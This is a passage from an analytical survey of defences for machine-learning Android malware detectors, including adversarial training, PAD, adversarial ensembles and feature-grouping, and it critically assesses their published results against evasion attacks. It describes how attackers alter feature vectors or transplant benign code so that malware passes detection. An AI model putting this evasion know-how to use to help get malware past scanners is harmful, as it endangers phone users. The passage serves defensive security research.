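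An error of that kind would help attackers because the detector would ignore malicious code. For instance, DexGuard's reflection option breaks up the call graph. It had little effect on Drebin in the 2017 experiment because the names of the API calls were still in the code, but a detector that relied on the call graph might have discarded some of those names.

A simple filter could still help against attacks that do not disguise their unreachable code. DroidBreaker adds API calls to code that never runs, and Scano and colleagues say they could use methods from earlier attacks to make these changes harder to filter out. Against a detector with a filter, DroidBreaker's success rates might be lower than those published, at least until attackers adapted. But a code filter would not affect permissions added to the manifest.

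Filtering would also suit a monotonic detector poorly. It only removes features, so with the same weights it can only lower the detector's score or leave it unchanged. The added features it removes could not have helped the attacker anyway, and any malicious code it discards by mistake makes the app look safer. The main benefit would be fewer false alarms on benign apps that contain unused library code.

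## Adversarial training on altered feature vectors

Adversarial training changes the data a detector learns from, whereas weight limits, restricted features and monotonic rules constrain the detector. During training, the designer alters malware to evade the detector, labels the altered samples as malware and trains the detector on them so that it learns to flag them. Researchers have mostly altered feature vectors rather than apps, because training requires a huge number of altered examples and a vector takes far less time to change.

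### The objective and one round of training

Al-Dujaili, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware*, treated training on yes/no features as a contest between an attacker and a trainer, and tested the idea on Windows programs. Li, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *PAD*, give the objective for Android detectors. In simplified notation, training looks for the weights θ that minimise the average over all training apps of

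L(θ, x, y) + β max L(θ, x′, 1)

L is the loss, which grows as the detector's output moves away from the correct label y (1 for malware, 0 for a benign app). The first term is the ordinary training loss. The second applies only to malware and is the highest loss that any permitted altered version x′ of the vector x can produce. The constant β sets how much the altered malware counts. Researchers call this a min-max objective because the trainer tries to minimize the loss that the attacker tries to maximize.

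One round of training goes as follows:

1. Take a small random sample of training apps.
2. For each malicious vector, calculate how the loss would respond to a small change in each feature.
3. Move the features in the direction that raises the loss most, and undo any change that the rules forbid. Repeat this step, typically dozens of times.
4. Round every feature to 0 or 1.
5. Adjust the weights to reduce the loss on the original apps, with their own labels, and on the altered vectors, labelled as malware.

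Each round of training changes the detector's weights, so the next round needs new altered vectors made against the updated weights. This makes adversarial training much slower than ordinary training.

Step 3 rarely finds the worst possible change. For a neural network, finding it exactly is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case. The detector therefore learns to resist only the changes that the search finds. According to Li and colleagues, attacks that Al-Dujaili's team had not used in training could still evade the models it hardened.

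### Why rounding and the rules for changes matter

The invented app from earlier scored +0.9. The table shows how different searches could change its vector, with the same weights and a bias of −1.0.

| Vector | SEND_SMS | getDeviceId() | BOOT_COMPLETED | Settings screen | Web address | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original malware | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | +0.9 |
| After gradual changes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.46 | 0.49 | −0.01 |
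| The same, rounded at 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | +0.9 |
| Two features removed | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.6 |
| Both benign features added | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1.0 |

The gradual search appears to succeed in the second row only because it adds 46% of a settings screen, which no app can contain. Rounding restores the original vector, so the trainer gains no new example. The same thing can happen when someone tests a finished detector, and the detector then looks robust because rounding undid the attack.

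Removing features causes a different problem. The fourth vector evades the detector, but an app without the SMS permission can't send the messages that made it malicious. A harmless alarm clock that restarts after a reboot could have the same vector, so training on that vector as malware would teach the detector to flag such apps.

An add-only rule excludes that vector and leaves the last one, which scores −1.0. Suppose one training step raises the bias and the weight of every feature in that vector by 0.1. After two steps, the altered malware scores +0.2 and the detector flags it. The benign messaging app from the previous section still passes, at −0.6. But a benign app whose only feature is SEND_SMS rises from −0.1 to +0.3 and becomes a false alarm, unless training on the benign apps in the sample lowers the weights again.

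These steps also move the negative weights towards zero. In a linear detector, add-only training therefore pushes towards a monotonic classifier without requiring one.

The rule must also match what attackers can do. An add-only rule leaves the detector unprepared for attacks that hide API calls, which DroidBreaker can do in working apps. If the rule allows too much, the detector learns from vectors that no malicious app could have. Training only on changes that are possible in working apps would avoid this, but each example would take longer to make.

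### The early experiments by Grosse and colleagues

Grosse, Papernot and colleagues tested a simple form of adversarial training on the original Drebin data in *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification* (2016). They published a later version as *Adversarial examples for malware detection* (2017). Their main detector was a neural network with two hidden layers of 200 units each. Before any attack, it missed 6% to 10% of the malware and had a false positive rate of 1.3% to 4.0%, depending on the share of malware in its training samples.

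The simulated attacker knew the network. It could add only features from the manifest, because adding a line there is easy and does not interfere with the app's functions. At each step, the attacker calculated which feature would most increase the network's confidence that the app was benign, and added it. Grosse and colleagues limited the attack to 20 additions so that an altered app would not have an unusual number of features. The average malicious app had 62, so 20 more brought it to 82, and a quarter of the malware already had 83 or more.

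The attack succeeded on 63% to 69% of the malware that the main network had detected, with about 14 additions on average. Against other network designs, its success rate ranged from 35% to 84%.

To harden the network, Grosse and colleagues altered some malware in this way and trained for one more pass on 20, 100 or 250 of the altered vectors, mixed with benign apps. The results varied with the share of malware in each training sample:

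- With a 30% share, 100 altered vectors lowered the attack success rate from 73% to 67%.
- With a 30% or 40% share, 250 altered vectors made the network easier to evade, and the success rate rose to as much as 79%.
- With a 50% share, only the set of 250 helped, and it lowered the rate from 69% to 68%.

These improvements are too small and inconsistent to show that the method worked. The 73% starting point is also doubtful, because the paper's main results give 63% for a network with the same design and the same share of malware. If the two figures come from separate training runs, chance changed the result more than retraining did.

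Grosse and colleagues report how much malware the retrained networks missed but not how many benign apps they flagged as malware. They ran only one round of retraining and suggested that repeating it, with new altered vectors for each new network, might work better. Training with the min-max objective generates new altered vectors continuously as the network changes.

When they also trained a network on manifest features alone, the attack success rate rose from about 62% to as much as 99%. This adds to the doubts about the manifest-only Sec-SVM, since an attacker who can add to the manifest can influence every feature such a detector uses.

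### PAD: a second network that looks for altered inputs

PAD (Principled Adversarial Malware Detection) uses two neural networks. The first classifies apps as malware or benign. The second scores how unusual each app's feature vector is compared with the training data. If this score is above a threshold and the first network classifies the app as benign, PAD returns "not sure" and leaves the app for further analysis. In the main tests, Li and colleagues set the threshold so that the second network would flag 5% of ordinary apps.

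Both networks learn from altered malware. At every step of the search, PAD tries three gradient methods, which differ in how they spread a change over the features, and keeps whichever result is most harmful after rounding. Li and colleagues left out component names and network addresses because attackers can change them easily, and used the 10,000 most common remaining features. Their rules let the attacker add features and hide some API calls, but not remove anything from the manifest.

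The search ignores side-effect features. Li and colleagues argue that this is safe because it only gives the attacker more options, the same logic as in Pierazzi and colleagues' proof about feature-space attacks. The reasoning is sound, but it requires the search to find the worst vector and the permitted changes to include everything a real attacker can do.

### What the guarantee covers

The second network is also meant to make the worst vector easier to find. An attacker who knows about both networks has to raise the first one's loss while keeping the second one's score, ψ, low. The search therefore maximises

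J(x′) = L(θ, x′, 1) − λψ(x′)

where λ sets how much the second score counts. The loss of a neural network resembles a landscape with many peaks, so a search that always climbs can get stuck on a low one. Li and colleagues built the second network so that ψ is convex, which means that it is shaped like a bowl. Subtracting a steep enough bowl from the landscape leaves a single peak, and climbing then leads towards the worst case.

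To make this precise, let A be the largest curvature of the loss, and let M and K be the smallest and largest curvature of the bowl. If λM > A, J has only one peak. Li and colleagues prove that after T steps,

remaining gap ÷ initial gap ≤ exp(−(T/d) × (λM − A)/(λK + A))

The gap is the difference in J between the worst permitted vector and the one the search has reached, and d is the number of features.

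With realistic numbers, this bound is very weak. The second fraction cannot exceed 1, because M cannot exceed K. With 10,000 features and 100 steps, the right-hand side is at least exp(−0.01), or about 0.99, so the theorem guarantees at best that the search closes about 1% of the gap. Guaranteeing 90% would take at least 23,000 steps. The search may do much better in practice.

The guarantee also depends on several assumptions:

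- The loss must change smoothly. Li and colleagues replaced one component of the network to achieve this, which slightly reduced accuracy.
- The bowl must curve upwards by at least some minimum amount everywhere. The design of the second network ensures that it is convex, but a convex function can still be flat in places.
- λ must be large enough. They used λ = 1 in training and checked the curvature of J on 100 random vectors from each of two datasets. On one of them, Malscan, J still curved upwards in some directions, so the condition for a single peak did not hold there.
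- The proof treats features as continuous, while a real app's features are 0 or 1.

A second theorem shows that training converges, apart from an error that depends on how well the search works. Neither theorem gives an upper limit on the share of malware that can evade PAD, so the evidence for its robustness comes from experiments.

### How PAD did in its own tests

Li and colleagues used a version of the Drebin dataset with 5,560 malicious and 42,333 benign apps, and Malscan, with about 11,600 of each from 2011 to 2018. They split both datasets at random. They compared PAD with a plain neural network and several earlier defences, including AT-MaxMA, a network trained on three gradient attacks. AT-MaxMA's designers also combined several such networks. The table shows error rates on unaltered apps, with PAD's second network switched off.

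| Dataset | Detector | Malware missed | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | Plain network | 3.6% | 0.45% |
| | AT-MaxMA | 1.7% | 3.1% |
| | PAD | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| Malscan | Plain network | 1.9% | 2.7% |
| | AT-MaxMA | 0.4% | 8.8% |
| | PAD | 0.4% | 8.6% |

Li and colleagues report that accuracy, the share of all apps classified correctly, fell by at most 2.16 percentage points. This figure obscures most of the harm to users. PAD raised five times as many false alarms as the plain network on Drebin and three times as many on Malscan. On 100,000 benign apps, the Malscan rates would mean about 8,600 false alarms instead of 2,700. The hardened networks also missed less unaltered malware, unlike Sec-SVM. Both effects occurred because the extra training examples were all labelled as malware, which made the networks more likely to flag any app. Without a comparison at the same false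 positive rate, it is unclear whether the plain network would have found as much malware with a lower threshold.

The white-box attacks took both networks into account. The table shows the share of altered malware, in percent, that each detector still handled correctly.

| Attack on the feature vector | Plain network, Drebin | PAD, Drebin | Plain network, Malscan | PAD, Malscan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
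| Additions chosen by Grosse and colleagues' method | 0 | 90.9 | 0 | 85.3 |
| Three gradient methods, run five times in a row | 0 | 88.7 | 0 | 83.5 |
| Imitating one benign app | 54.9 | 94.2 | 49.3 | 83.7 |
| Imitating 30 benign apps and keeping the best result | 10.0 | 74.3 | 7.0 | 53.7 |

PAD did far better than AT-MaxMA against the repeated gradient attack on Malscan, where AT-MaxMA scored only 47.1%. Against imitation of 30 benign apps, PAD led by only about one percentage point. The imitation attacker needs to query the detector but doesn't need to know its weights. Demontis and colleagues had found the same weakness in linear detectors with their mimicry test.

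More adversarial training improved detection of imitation attacks but made detection worse on unaltered apps. When Li and colleagues gave altered malware ten times as much weight in training on the Drebin dataset, PAD's accuracy against imitation rose from 74.3% to 85.3%, but its F1 on unaltered apps fell from about 90% to 78%.

### PAD against rebuilt apps

Li and colleagues then turned the altered vectors from three attacks back into apps. This worked for almost all of the 1,100 malicious test apps from Drebin and about 90% of the 3,100 from Malscan. For each attack and dataset, they installed 100 randomly chosen apps on an emulator and ran a program that taps the screen at random. An app passed if the altered version opened the same screens as the original, and the researchers checked failures by hand.

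| Out of 100 apps | Installed | Passed the screen test |
|---|---|---|
| Drebin, unaltered | 89 | 80 |
| Drebin, altered | 89 | 65 to 68 |
| Malscan, unaltered | 86 | 76 |
| Malscan, altered | 83 to 86 | 58 to 65 |

Some of the failures were unrelated to the attacks, since 20 to 24 of the unaltered apps failed too. Others happened because the added code failed Android's checks, or because hiding an API call broke apps that verify the call's name. The screen test is weaker than the one Scano and colleagues later used because it does not cover what an app does in the background.

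PAD resisted the two gradient-based attacks in this test but had limited success against an attack that imitated 30 benign apps, much as it had with altered vectors. Li and colleagues also sent the apps to commercial scanners. PAD did about as well as Microsoft's scanner, better than McAfee, Symantec and Comodo, and worse than Avira and ESET-NOD32. The comparison puts PAD at a disadvantage because the attacker knew its features but not those of the scanners.

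These results support the claim that some robustness to altered feature vectors carries over to altered apps. But each app came from an attack on a vector, so the test is weak evidence of robustness against an attacker who searches directly for changes to the app. The detection figures also include altered apps that no longer worked.

### The 2025 retest with a stronger attack

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*, Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025) suspected that earlier attacks had made the defences look stronger than they were. Those attacks ran for few steps, used the same settings against every defence, and often lost their effect when the features were rounded. Their attack, sigma-binary, addresses these weaknesses.

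Sigma-binary looks for the smallest number of changed features that gets a vector past the detector. A plain count of changes has no useful gradient, so the attack uses a smooth approximation in which each feature adds almost nothing if unchanged and nearly 1 if clearly changed. A gradient search can then reduce the count and evade the detector at the same time. If there is a second network, the search must get past that too.

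The attack also rounds differently, switching features one at a time, starting with those that changed most, until the detector accepts the vector. In the invented example, the web address had reached 0.49 and the settings screen 0.46, so ordinary rounding discarded both. Sigma-binary would switch on the web address first and then stop, because that one change lowers the score to −0.3.

Jafari and Shameli-Sendi tested eight models on Malscan, using attacks designed with full knowledge of each model. Four of the models (KDE, DLA, DNN+ and ICNN) add a detector of altered inputs to a network but don't train the two together on attacks aimed at both. AT-rFGSM is a network trained on a single gradient attack. PAD and the four similar designs treated every suspicious app as malware in these tests. The false positive rates are for unaltered apps.

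| Defence | Evaded with up to 10 changes | Up to 50 changes | No limit | Median number of changes | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 94.8% | 100% | 100% | 4 | 3.1% |
| KDE, DLA, DNN+ and ICNN | 91.2% to 97.5% | 100% | 100% | 4 | 4.3% to 10.6% |
| AT-rFGSM | 51.4% | 92.0% | 99.5% | 10 | 6.5% |
| AT-MaxMA | 23.3% | 65.2% | 96.6% | 30 | 9.6% |
| PAD | 36.3% | 89.8% | 94.6% | 13 | 10.4% |

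Adversarial training clearly made evasion harder. ICNN, which has PAD's two-network design but not its adversarial training, was no harder to evade than the plain network. The best defence depends on how many changes the attacker can make. AT-MaxMA held up better than PAD at 10 and 50 changes, and PAD was better, by two percentage points, only when there was no limit. Each raised about three times as many false alarms as the plain network.

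Li and colleagues reported that no gradient attack on Malscan succeeded more than about 17% of the time against PAD. The new attack explains only part of the jump to 94.6%, because an older gradient method, PGD-ℓ2, also rose from about 4% of the malware in the original test to 79.9% in the retest. Li and colleagues ran PGD-ℓ2 for 200 steps, while Jafari and Shameli-Sendi allowed 10,000, adjusted its settings to each defence and used the better rounding method. Li and colleagues also concluded that more steps would not help an attacker, because PAD's training was guaranteed to converge. The retest contradicts this and is consistent with the bound being weak at realistic numbers of steps.

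The retest also showed that PAD's protection came almost entirely from its second network. When the attacker did not know about that network, it caught 96.7% of the altered malware, all of which the first network classified as benign. PAD was highly effective only while the attacker was unaware of the second network, so it fails Kerckhoffs's principle, which requires a system to stay secure even when the attacker knows its design.

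(Both papers report about 3,100 malicious test apps in Malscan, although they set aside 20% of the data for testing, which should give about 2,300. Neither explains the difference.)

Jafari and Shameli-Sendi changed only feature vectors, so their results can show that a defence is weak in feature space, but not that a working app would evade it. DroidBreaker did as well on real apps as a feature-space attack did on vectors, but it targeted Drebin and Sec-SVM, which are linear detectors with different features. Still, PAD failed to resist most permitted vectors in the retest, which undermines the argument that it must resist real apps because it resists every permitted vector.

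## Ensembles of adversarially trained networks

PAD gives its second network a different job from the first. Li and Li (2020), in *Adversarial Deep Ensemble*, had earlier combined five networks that all do the same job, classifying apps, and trained them on altered malware. They hoped that a change which misleads one network would fail to mislead the others. They also trained a single network on the same attacks, AT-MA, so their results show how much the combination itself adds. (The AT-MaxMA network in the tests of PAD is a later version of AT-MA.)

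### How the five networks work together

Each network has two hidden layers of 160 units and reads the same 10,000 Drebin features. For every app it produces two raw scores, called logits, one for malware and one for benign. The ensemble averages the logits before making a decision. If Zᵢ(x) is network i's malware logit minus its benign logit, the ensemble's score is

Z(x) = w₁Z₁(x) + w₂Z₂(x) + … + w₅Z₅(x)

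and a positive score means malware. The weights wᵢ are never negative and add up to 1. Training chooses them by keeping the networks fixed and searching for the weights that give the lowest loss.

The training follows the min-max procedure of the previous section, with a stronger attacker. For each malicious vector, the trainer runs four gradient searches:

- one that changes a single feature at a time
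- one that changes many features by the same small amount
- one that changes each feature in proportion to its effect on the loss
- one that starts from a random point and adapts its step size as it goes.

Each search takes 50 or 100 steps. The trainer keeps whichever result gives the whole ensemble the highest loss, and the networks learn to flag it. Li and Li call this a mixture of attacks and used it because earlier work had shown that a network trained on one attack often fails against another.

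One version of the ensemble, ADE-MA, learns only from attacks on the ensemble as a whole. The diversified version, dADE-MA, also trains each of the five networks individually. Four each train on malware altered by a different one of the four searches, and the fifth trains on unaltered apps.

The searches could add almost every kind of feature and hide some kinds, such as component names and certain API calls. Component names made up 8,619 of the 10,000 features, so most of the networks' input was easy to change.

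### When averaging helps and when it doesn't

An invented ensemble of three equally weighted networks shows what averaging can and can't prevent.

| | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Average | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original malware | +2.0 | +1.0 | +3.0 | +2.0 | Malware |
| Change that fools network 1 | −1.0 | +1.0 | +3.0 | +1.0 | Malware |
| Change that fools network 1 badly | −5.0 | +1.0 | +3.0 | −0.3 | Benign |
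| Change that lowers every score by 2.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | Benign |

In the second row, the other two networks correct the mistake. In the third, they still flag the app, but logits are unbounded, so one very confident mistake outweighs them both. A majority vote would have caught this app. In the last row, the change affects all three networks alike, so averaging doesn't reduce it.

Li and Li analyse this by comparing each network with an ideal one. They define a network's error as the average squared difference between its logits and the ideal network's, measured on altered malware. If the networks' errors tend to point in the same direction or are unrelated, then for an ensemble of l networks

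ensemble error ≥ smallest error of any member ÷ l

Five networks can therefore reduce the error to a fifth of the best member's at best. The theorem gives only a lower limit, so it doesn't guarantee any reduction. Li and Li conclude that an ensemble can be more robust than its best member, but that its error can be arbitrarily large if the members can't resist the attack.

How much averaging helps depends on how much of their error the networks share. Suppose all five have the same error e and equal weights, and let ρ be the average product of two networks' errors, divided by e. The ensemble's error is then

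e × (1/5 + 4ρ/5)

This ranges from e/5 when ρ = 0, the best case, to e when ρ = 1, where the other four networks add nothing. An attacker who knows the ensemble will look for changes that give ρ = 1.

Li and Li measured the correlation between the member networks' malware logits on altered Drebin malware. For ADE-MA, the average correlation between two networks was 0.40 when the attacker imitated benign apps and 0.18 under their strongest mixture of attacks. For dADE-MA, the averages were 0.56 and 0.39. dADE-MA was meant to have more diverse members, but its members agreed more, perhaps because the extra training made four of them resistant to altered malware on their own.

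These correlations are a poor measure of robustness. A shift that all the networks share doesn't change their correlation, so five networks could each score altered malware far too low and still show a correlation near zero. The lowest correlation, 0.18, was ADE-MA's under the mixture of attacks that was most effective against it.

### The cost on unaltered apps

Li and Li used 5,615 malicious and 42,333 benign apps from Drebin, and 15,467 malicious and 91,295 benign apps from AndroZoo, all dated July to December 2017. They trained on 60% of each dataset, used 20% to choose between models, and tested on the remaining 20%.

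| Dataset | Detector | Malware missed | False positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | Plain network | 3.7% | 0.3% | 96.9% |
| | AT-MA (one network) | 1.6% | 3.7% | 87.2% |
| | ADE-MA | 1.6% | 5.0% | 83.6% |
| | dADE-MA | 2.0% | 3.7% | 86.9% |
| AndroZoo | Plain network | 2.7% | 0.5% | 97.3% |
| | AT-MA (one network) | 1.3% | 2.1% | 93.6% |
| | ADE-MA | 1.5% | 4.3% | 88.3% |
| | dADE-MA | 1.6% | 3.7% | 89.8% |

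ADE-MA's false positive rate was about fifteen times the plain network's on Drebin and nine times on AndroZoo, though Li and Li call the effect small. On the Drebin test set, ADE-MA caught about 24 more malicious apps than the plain network and raised about 390 more false alarms. As with PAD, there is no comparison at a fixed false positive rate.

Adversarial training causes most of this drawback, since AT-MA has it too. But ADE-MA raised more false alarms than AT-MA on both datasets without catching more malware. Li and Li suggest that the ensemble gives more weight to altered samples that are outliers.

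A related weakness is that dADE-MA seems to rely on evidence that an app is benign, which monotonic classifiers avoid. Li and Li estimated its 20 most important features on Drebin, and 18 of them helped it to recognise benign apps. The fifth most important was a screen from Google's advertising library, which they regard as neutral. They conclude that the hardened ensemble turns to less informative features, which makes it harder to attack but less accurate.

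### Results by type of attack

Li and Li ran 26 attacks on 800 malicious apps from each test set. Most of the attacks changed only feature vectors, with no limit on how many features they could change. The table shows the percentage of malware each detector still flagged.

| Attack | AT-MA, Drebin | ADE-MA, Drebin | dADE-MA, Drebin | AT-MA, AndroZoo | ADE-MA, AndroZoo | dADE-MA, AndroZoo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
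| None | 98.4 | 98.4 | 98.3 | 98.8 | 98.3 | 98.1 |
| Additions chosen by Grosse and colleagues' method | 92.0 | 88.3 | 89.9 | 92.3 | 89.3 | 89.4 |
| Many small changes at once | 72.4 | 81.8 | 84.5 | 52.4 | 92.1 | 88.1 |
| Imitating one benign app | 95.8 | 98.1 | 94.8 | 58.1 | 69.4 | 71.0 |
| Imitating 30 benign apps and keeping the best result | 80.4 | 83.0 | 77.8 | 22.9 | 48.9 | 46.3 |
| Gradient search that also moves towards benign apps (GDKDE) | 70.1 | 76.1 | 71.1 | 30.6 | 54.5 | 50.9 |
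| Best of four gradient searches | 71.1 | 71.0 | 79.6 | 42.3 | 83.9 | 82.8 |
| The same, repeated up to five times | 65.1 | 38.3 | 52.8 | 29.8 | 59.6 | 72.8 |
| Repeated, with GDKDE as a fifth search | 63.1 | 36.1 | 51.0 | 19.1 | 36.5 | 30.1 |

The plain network detected almost none of the malware under the gradient attacks on Drebin, so all three hardened detectors were a large improvement. On Drebin, dADE-MA kept a detection rate of at least 89.75% under 19 of the 26 attacks. That count overstates its robustness, because some of the 19 attacks hardly affected any adversarially trained network. Two gradient attacks, BGA and FGSM, left detection at or within a fraction of a point of its original level.

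The ensembles failed mainly in two situations, one of which was when the attacker made malware resemble benign apps. Li and Li's mimicry attacker knew the features and had the data but not the network's weights, and still got more than half of the AndroZoo malware past both ensembles. Li and Li think this malware already had features closer to those of benign apps. Adding networks helps little against this attack because all five use the same features and learn from the same benign apps.

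The ensembles were also tested against a repeated mixture of attacks, in which each round starts from the best result of the previous one. They had trained against the best of four searches, but without this repetition. Repeating the mixture lowered ADE-MA's detection rate on Drebin from 71.0% to 38.3%, while AT-MA's fell by only six points.

Li and Li conclude that an ensemble adds robustness when its members are robust enough. Their results on the two datasets are hard to reconcile with this. Under the repeated mixture, the single network, AT-MA, held up fairly well on Drebin, and the ensembles did worse. On AndroZoo, AT-MA did badly and the ensembles did much better. The comparison is indirect because AT-MA was not a member of either ensemble. Testing the five members separately would have shown whether the conclusion holds, but Li and Li compare the ensembles only with other detectors.

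Against the same attacks, ADE-MA tended to do better than AT-MA when the attacker took few steps and worse when the attacker took many. With enough steps, GDKDE evaded every hardened model. This fits Jafari and Shameli-Sendi's later results with longer searches, though they didn't test the ensembles.

Part of the protection also came from keeping the detector secret. ADE-MA flagged 97.3% of the feature vectors from the strongest mixture of attacks when Li and Li altered Drebin malware to evade the other detectors. It flagged 36.1% when the same attack targeted ADE-MA directly. The direct attack on dADE-MA changed about 45 features on average, though it was designed to maximize the loss rather than minimize the number of changes.

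### Tests on apps

In five of the 26 attacks, Li and Li obfuscated the apps with a tool called AVPASS, without tailoring the changes to any detector. On AndroZoo, inserting junk code reduced the plain network's detection rate to 31.4%, while ADE-MA's stayed at 98.1%. With four obfuscation techniques combined, the plain network detected 13.8% of the apps, AT-MA 48.3% and ADE-MA 100%. The 100% is the ensemble's best result on real files, but the sample was probably tiny. Every percentage for the combined attack is a multiple of 1/29, which suggests that AVPASS successfully processed as few as 29 apps.

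Bostani and Moonsamy (2021) ran an independent and harder test in *EvadeDroid*. Their attack copies pieces of code from benign apps into malware, using Pierazzi and colleagues' transplantation tool. The attack requires no knowledge of the target's features, training data or weights. It adds a randomly chosen piece, queries the detector, and keeps the piece if the detector now rates the app as more benign. In another version, the attacker sees only the detector's label. Bostani (2025), in *Rethinking the Security of Machine Learning in Malware Detection*, argues that this version is the realistic one, because detectors in use typically return nothing more.

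Bostani and Moonsamy tested the attack on 1,000 malicious apps and five detectors, including ADE-MA and Sec-SVM.

| Detector | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| MaMaDroid (patterns of API calls) | 95% |
| Drebin | 89% |
| ADE-MA | 86% |
| Sec-SVM | 85% |
| Opcode-SVM (sequences of bytecode instructions) | 80% |

The attack needed only one to nine queries, depending on the detector. It evaded ADE-MA three percentage points less often than plain Drebin, and the most resistant detector, Opcode-SVM, was not a hardened design. The ensemble had resisted vectors altered to evade other detectors, but it did little to stop random pieces of benign code chosen with a few queries. One likely reason is that transplanting benign code has much the same effect as the mimicry attack.

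Bostani and Moonsamy assumed that the defender could neither retrain on their altered apps nor block suspicious queries. Blocking would probably achieve little because the attack needs so few queries per app, but retraining might help.

The success rates also depend on whether the apps still worked. According to Scano and colleagues, the check on EvadeDroid's apps involved installing and starting them, simulating random taps, and looking at the phone's log. The check did not compare the apps' calls with those of the originals. They rate the share of working apps as medium but did not measure it. If EvadeDroid's apps worked as often as those from the repaired transplantation attack (64% or 76%), its success rate against ADE-MA would fall from 86% to between 55% and 65%. The true figure could be higher, since EvadeDroid tries to insert as little code as possible.

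### The ensemble authors' own altered apps

Li and Li ran their strongest mixture of attacks against dADE-MA on 800 malicious Drebin apps, rebuilt the apps from the altered vectors, and sent them to VirusTotal. About 99% of the originals had triggered at least 24 scanners. Most of the altered apps triggered fewer than 25, but none evaded every scanner.

Li and Li picked ten altered apps and ran them on an emulator alongside the originals to check whether they still worked. Two of the originals did not run, which left eight pairs. Of the eight altered apps, three ran, two installed but did not run, and three did not install. Li and Li said that preserving malicious behaviour needed more research.

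The 2026 retest by Scano and colleagues confirmed the problem on a larger sample. Scano and colleagues could not build a single app from their own data with Li and Li's attack code, so they tested 100 altered apps that Li and Li had released. All 100 passed the installation test. Of the 50 that went on to the later tests, 20 ran without a fatal error and 8 made all the calls recorded from the original. The functional rate was therefore 16%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 8% to 29%.

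Scano and colleagues traced the failures to programming errors. The software sometimes put text where Android's bytecode does not allow it, renamed components in some places but not in others, and hid API calls in a way the app could not undo at runtime.

These errors make the rebuilt apps useless as evidence about the ensemble's robustness. Suppose an ensemble flags 80 of 100 such apps, but only 16 of the 100 work. The 80 could include all 16 working apps or none of them, so the ensemble could have stopped every real threat or none with the same 80% detection rate. The errors do not affect the ensemble's training or most of its published results, which came from altered vectors and involved no apps.

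The broken apps also do not show that the attacks on the ensemble were unrealistic, because DroidBreaker makes many of the same kinds of change and most of its apps still work. Its black-box version modified more than 300 components per app on average, far more than the 45 or so features that Li and Li's attack changed to mislead dADE-MA. A working app with about 45 changed features is therefore plausible, although some of the combinations in Li and Li's vectors may be impossible. Scano and colleagues did not run DroidBreaker against the ensemble, and no published study seems to have tested the ensemble on modified apps whose behaviour was compared with that of the originals.

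## Adversarial training with examples that real apps could produce

PAD and the ensembles were trained on altered feature vectors, many of which could not belong to a working app. Designers can instead use changes that a real app could contain, so that training focuses on weaknesses attackers can exploit. But in experiments that Bostani describes, making such an example by transplanting code into a malicious app took 221 seconds on average, too long to repeat in every round of training.

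### Training on altered apps

Two earlier studies suggest that training on realizable examples is worth the extra work. In Berger and colleagues' experiments, retraining on altered apps protected far better than retraining on altered vectors. Cortellazzi and colleagues added adversarial training to the 2020 transplantation study in an extended version published in 2025, using about 150,000 apps from 2016 and 2018. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers* (Bostani, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2024) reports that in this extended study, realizable training examples gave more robustness against realistic attacks than unrealizable ones, and unrealizable examples made detectors worse on unaltered apps. Bostani, Pierazzi and colleagues agree about unaltered apps, with exceptions, but dispute that realizable examples always give more robustness. Four of the six researchers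 on the 2024 paper also worked on the extended study, so they are partly revising their own conclusion.

The amount of altered malware in the training data matters too. Bostani retrained Drebin on malware altered by EvadeDroid, the black-box transplantation attack, using a training set with about 2,000 malicious apps.

| Altered malware in the training set | Detection rate, unaltered apps | False positive rate |
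|---|---|---|
| None | 80.8% | 1.7% |
| 500 | 78.3% | 1.4% |
| 1,000 | 74.9% | 0.9% |
| 1,500 | 68.7% | 0.5% |
| 1,769 | 32.7% | 0.2% |

Retraining stopped EvadeDroid, but the last detector missed two thirds of ordinary malware. The altered apps apparently replaced their originals, which would have left only about 230 unaltered malicious apps to learn from. Because the false positive rate also fell, a lower threshold would recover some of the loss. (The dissertation's text describes the last row as a reduction of 32.7%, which would leave a higher detection rate than its table gives.)

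### Learning which features belong together

In *Level Up with ML Vulnerability Identification*, Bostani, Zhao and colleagues (2022; final version published by ACM in 2025) looked for a way to get realistic examples without building apps. They started from the fact that parts of an app depend on one another. For example, an app that sends text messages calls Android's SmsManager class and requests the SEND_SMS permission. A feature vector that has the call but not the permission looks unlike an ordinary app's.

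The method learns such dependencies from the training apps. For yes/no features it uses the phi coefficient, a standard measure of how strongly two features go together:

φ = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

Here a is the number of apps with both features, b is the number with only the first, c is the number with only the second, and d is the number with neither. φ is 1 if the two features always occur together and 0 if they are unrelated.

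The researchers then sort the features into groups:

1. Calculate φ for every pair of features. With 10,000 features, that makes about 50 million pairs.
2. Record the pairs with φ = 1 as features that must appear together.
3. From each set of features with φ above 0.9, pick one at random as the centre of a group.
4. Assign every other feature to the centre that it can reach through the strongest chain of correlations. A chain is only as strong as its weakest link.

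Suppose feature C correlates at 0.3 with centre A and 0.7 with feature B, and B correlates at 0.8 with A. The chain from C through B to A has a strength of 0.7, so C joins A's group even if its direct correlation with another centre is 0.5.

When the training search adds a feature to a malicious vector, the method also adds every feature that always accompanies it, plus whichever other member of its group most helps evasion. For example, the search might try to add a web address used by an advertising library. In the training apps, this address always occurs with the name of the library's screen, and often with a permission to check the network connection. The method would add all three features if they fit within the perturbation budget, and none of them otherwise. The two accompanying features approximate the side-effect features that a real transplant would bring with it.

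### What the learned rules miss

Correlation has no direction, but many dependencies in software do. Imagine 1,000 apps of which 50 request SEND_SMS and 40 of those 50 contain the call that sends a message. No app has the call without the permission, so in this sample the call always implies the permission. Yet

φ = (40 × 950 − 10 × 0) / √(50 × 950 × 40 × 960) ≈ 0.89

because ten apps request the permission without making the call. The method would not record the two as inseparable. It could add the call with some other member of its group and leave out the permission, which is the kind of vector it should prevent.

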